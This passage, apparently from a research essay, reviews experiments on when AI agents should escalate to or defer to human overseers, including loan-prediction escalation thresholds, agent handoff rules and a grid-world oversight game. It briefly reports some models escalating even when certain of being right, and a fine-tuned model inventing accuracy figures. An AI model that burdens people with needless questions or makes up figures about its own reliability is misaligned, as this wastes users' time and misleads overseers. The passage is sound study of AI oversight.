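Tong's warehouse robot example gives another prediction to test. Asking reduces the benefit by 100, and the accident reduces it by 840. If both parties treat a question as a warning, a robot that has found a fault should ask whenever it thinks there is more than a 100/840 (about 12%) chance that the operator would want to avoid such an accident. If the operator doesn't read questions as warnings and thinks a fault is unlikely, the robot should not ask. An experimenter could test this by changing only what the model knows about how the operator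 interprets questions.

Even a perfect match would leave some doubt, because a model given all the probabilities in its prompt may just be doing the calculation the prompt seems to call for. A better test would have the model infer the user's reliability from a record of her past decisions, and would embed the choices in ordinary work.

### Experiments that come close

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested part of this with eight language models. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then chose between acting on the prediction and passing the case to a human. A hint told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind. If asking costs *c* and a mistake costs *w*, the cheapest policy is to ask whenever the probability of being right is below

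1 − *c*/*w*

This is the off-switch game with a human who never errs but whose time has a price.

All eight models asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, as the theory predicts. But the threshold, the accuracy at which a model asked half of the time, ranged from about 53% to over 90%. Neither figure is a mistake in itself, because the basic prompt didn't say how bad an error or a question would be. A threshold of 53% implies that an error is about twice as bad as a question, and a threshold of 91% implies that it is about eleven times as bad. Two models had fitted thresholds above 100%, meaning that they would tend to ask even when certain of being right, which an assistant that put any value on the human's time would not do.

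When the prompt stated that an error was four times as bad as asking a question, Qwen3.5-9B should have asked whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. It made the better choice in 62.0% of cases without this statement, 63.9% with it, and 78.8% when it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning on worked calculations raised this to 100%, even on a type of task left out of the training. When the prompt gave no hint about the model's accuracy, the fine-tuned model invented accuracy figures and fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the rule but not to estimate its own reliability. The study also treats the human's decision as correct by definition, so it can't show whether models ask less when the human is error-prone.

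*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the missing quantity in its model of a junior AI agent that can hand a task to a senior one. At the last step, the junior should hand over the task if its own chance of success is below *q* − γ/*L*, where *q* is the senior's reliability, γ is the penalty for handing over and *L* is the loss from failure. The staircase above follows the same rule, where *q* is one minus the user's error rate and γ is zero. An experiment could vary *q* directly.

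An advantage of testing agents trained by reinforcement learning is that the experimenter chooses the reward. In *The Oversight Game*, an agent crossed a grid containing lava while a second learner acted as overseer. The overseer was deliberately weak. It did not know the goal, and when it stepped in, it picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer near the lava and to act alone elsewhere, and the pair reached the goal without a safety violation. Two 30-billion-parameter language models, one as agent and one as overseer, learned a similar division of labour on tasks involving software tools. Both experiments show that an agent can learn to defer selectively when the reward favours it, even to an overseer with little skill.

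None of these studies varies both the overseer's reliability and what the agent alone knows. *The Oversight Game* could be adapted to vary both by making the random overseer choose lava at a set rate and hiding some of the lava from the overseer.
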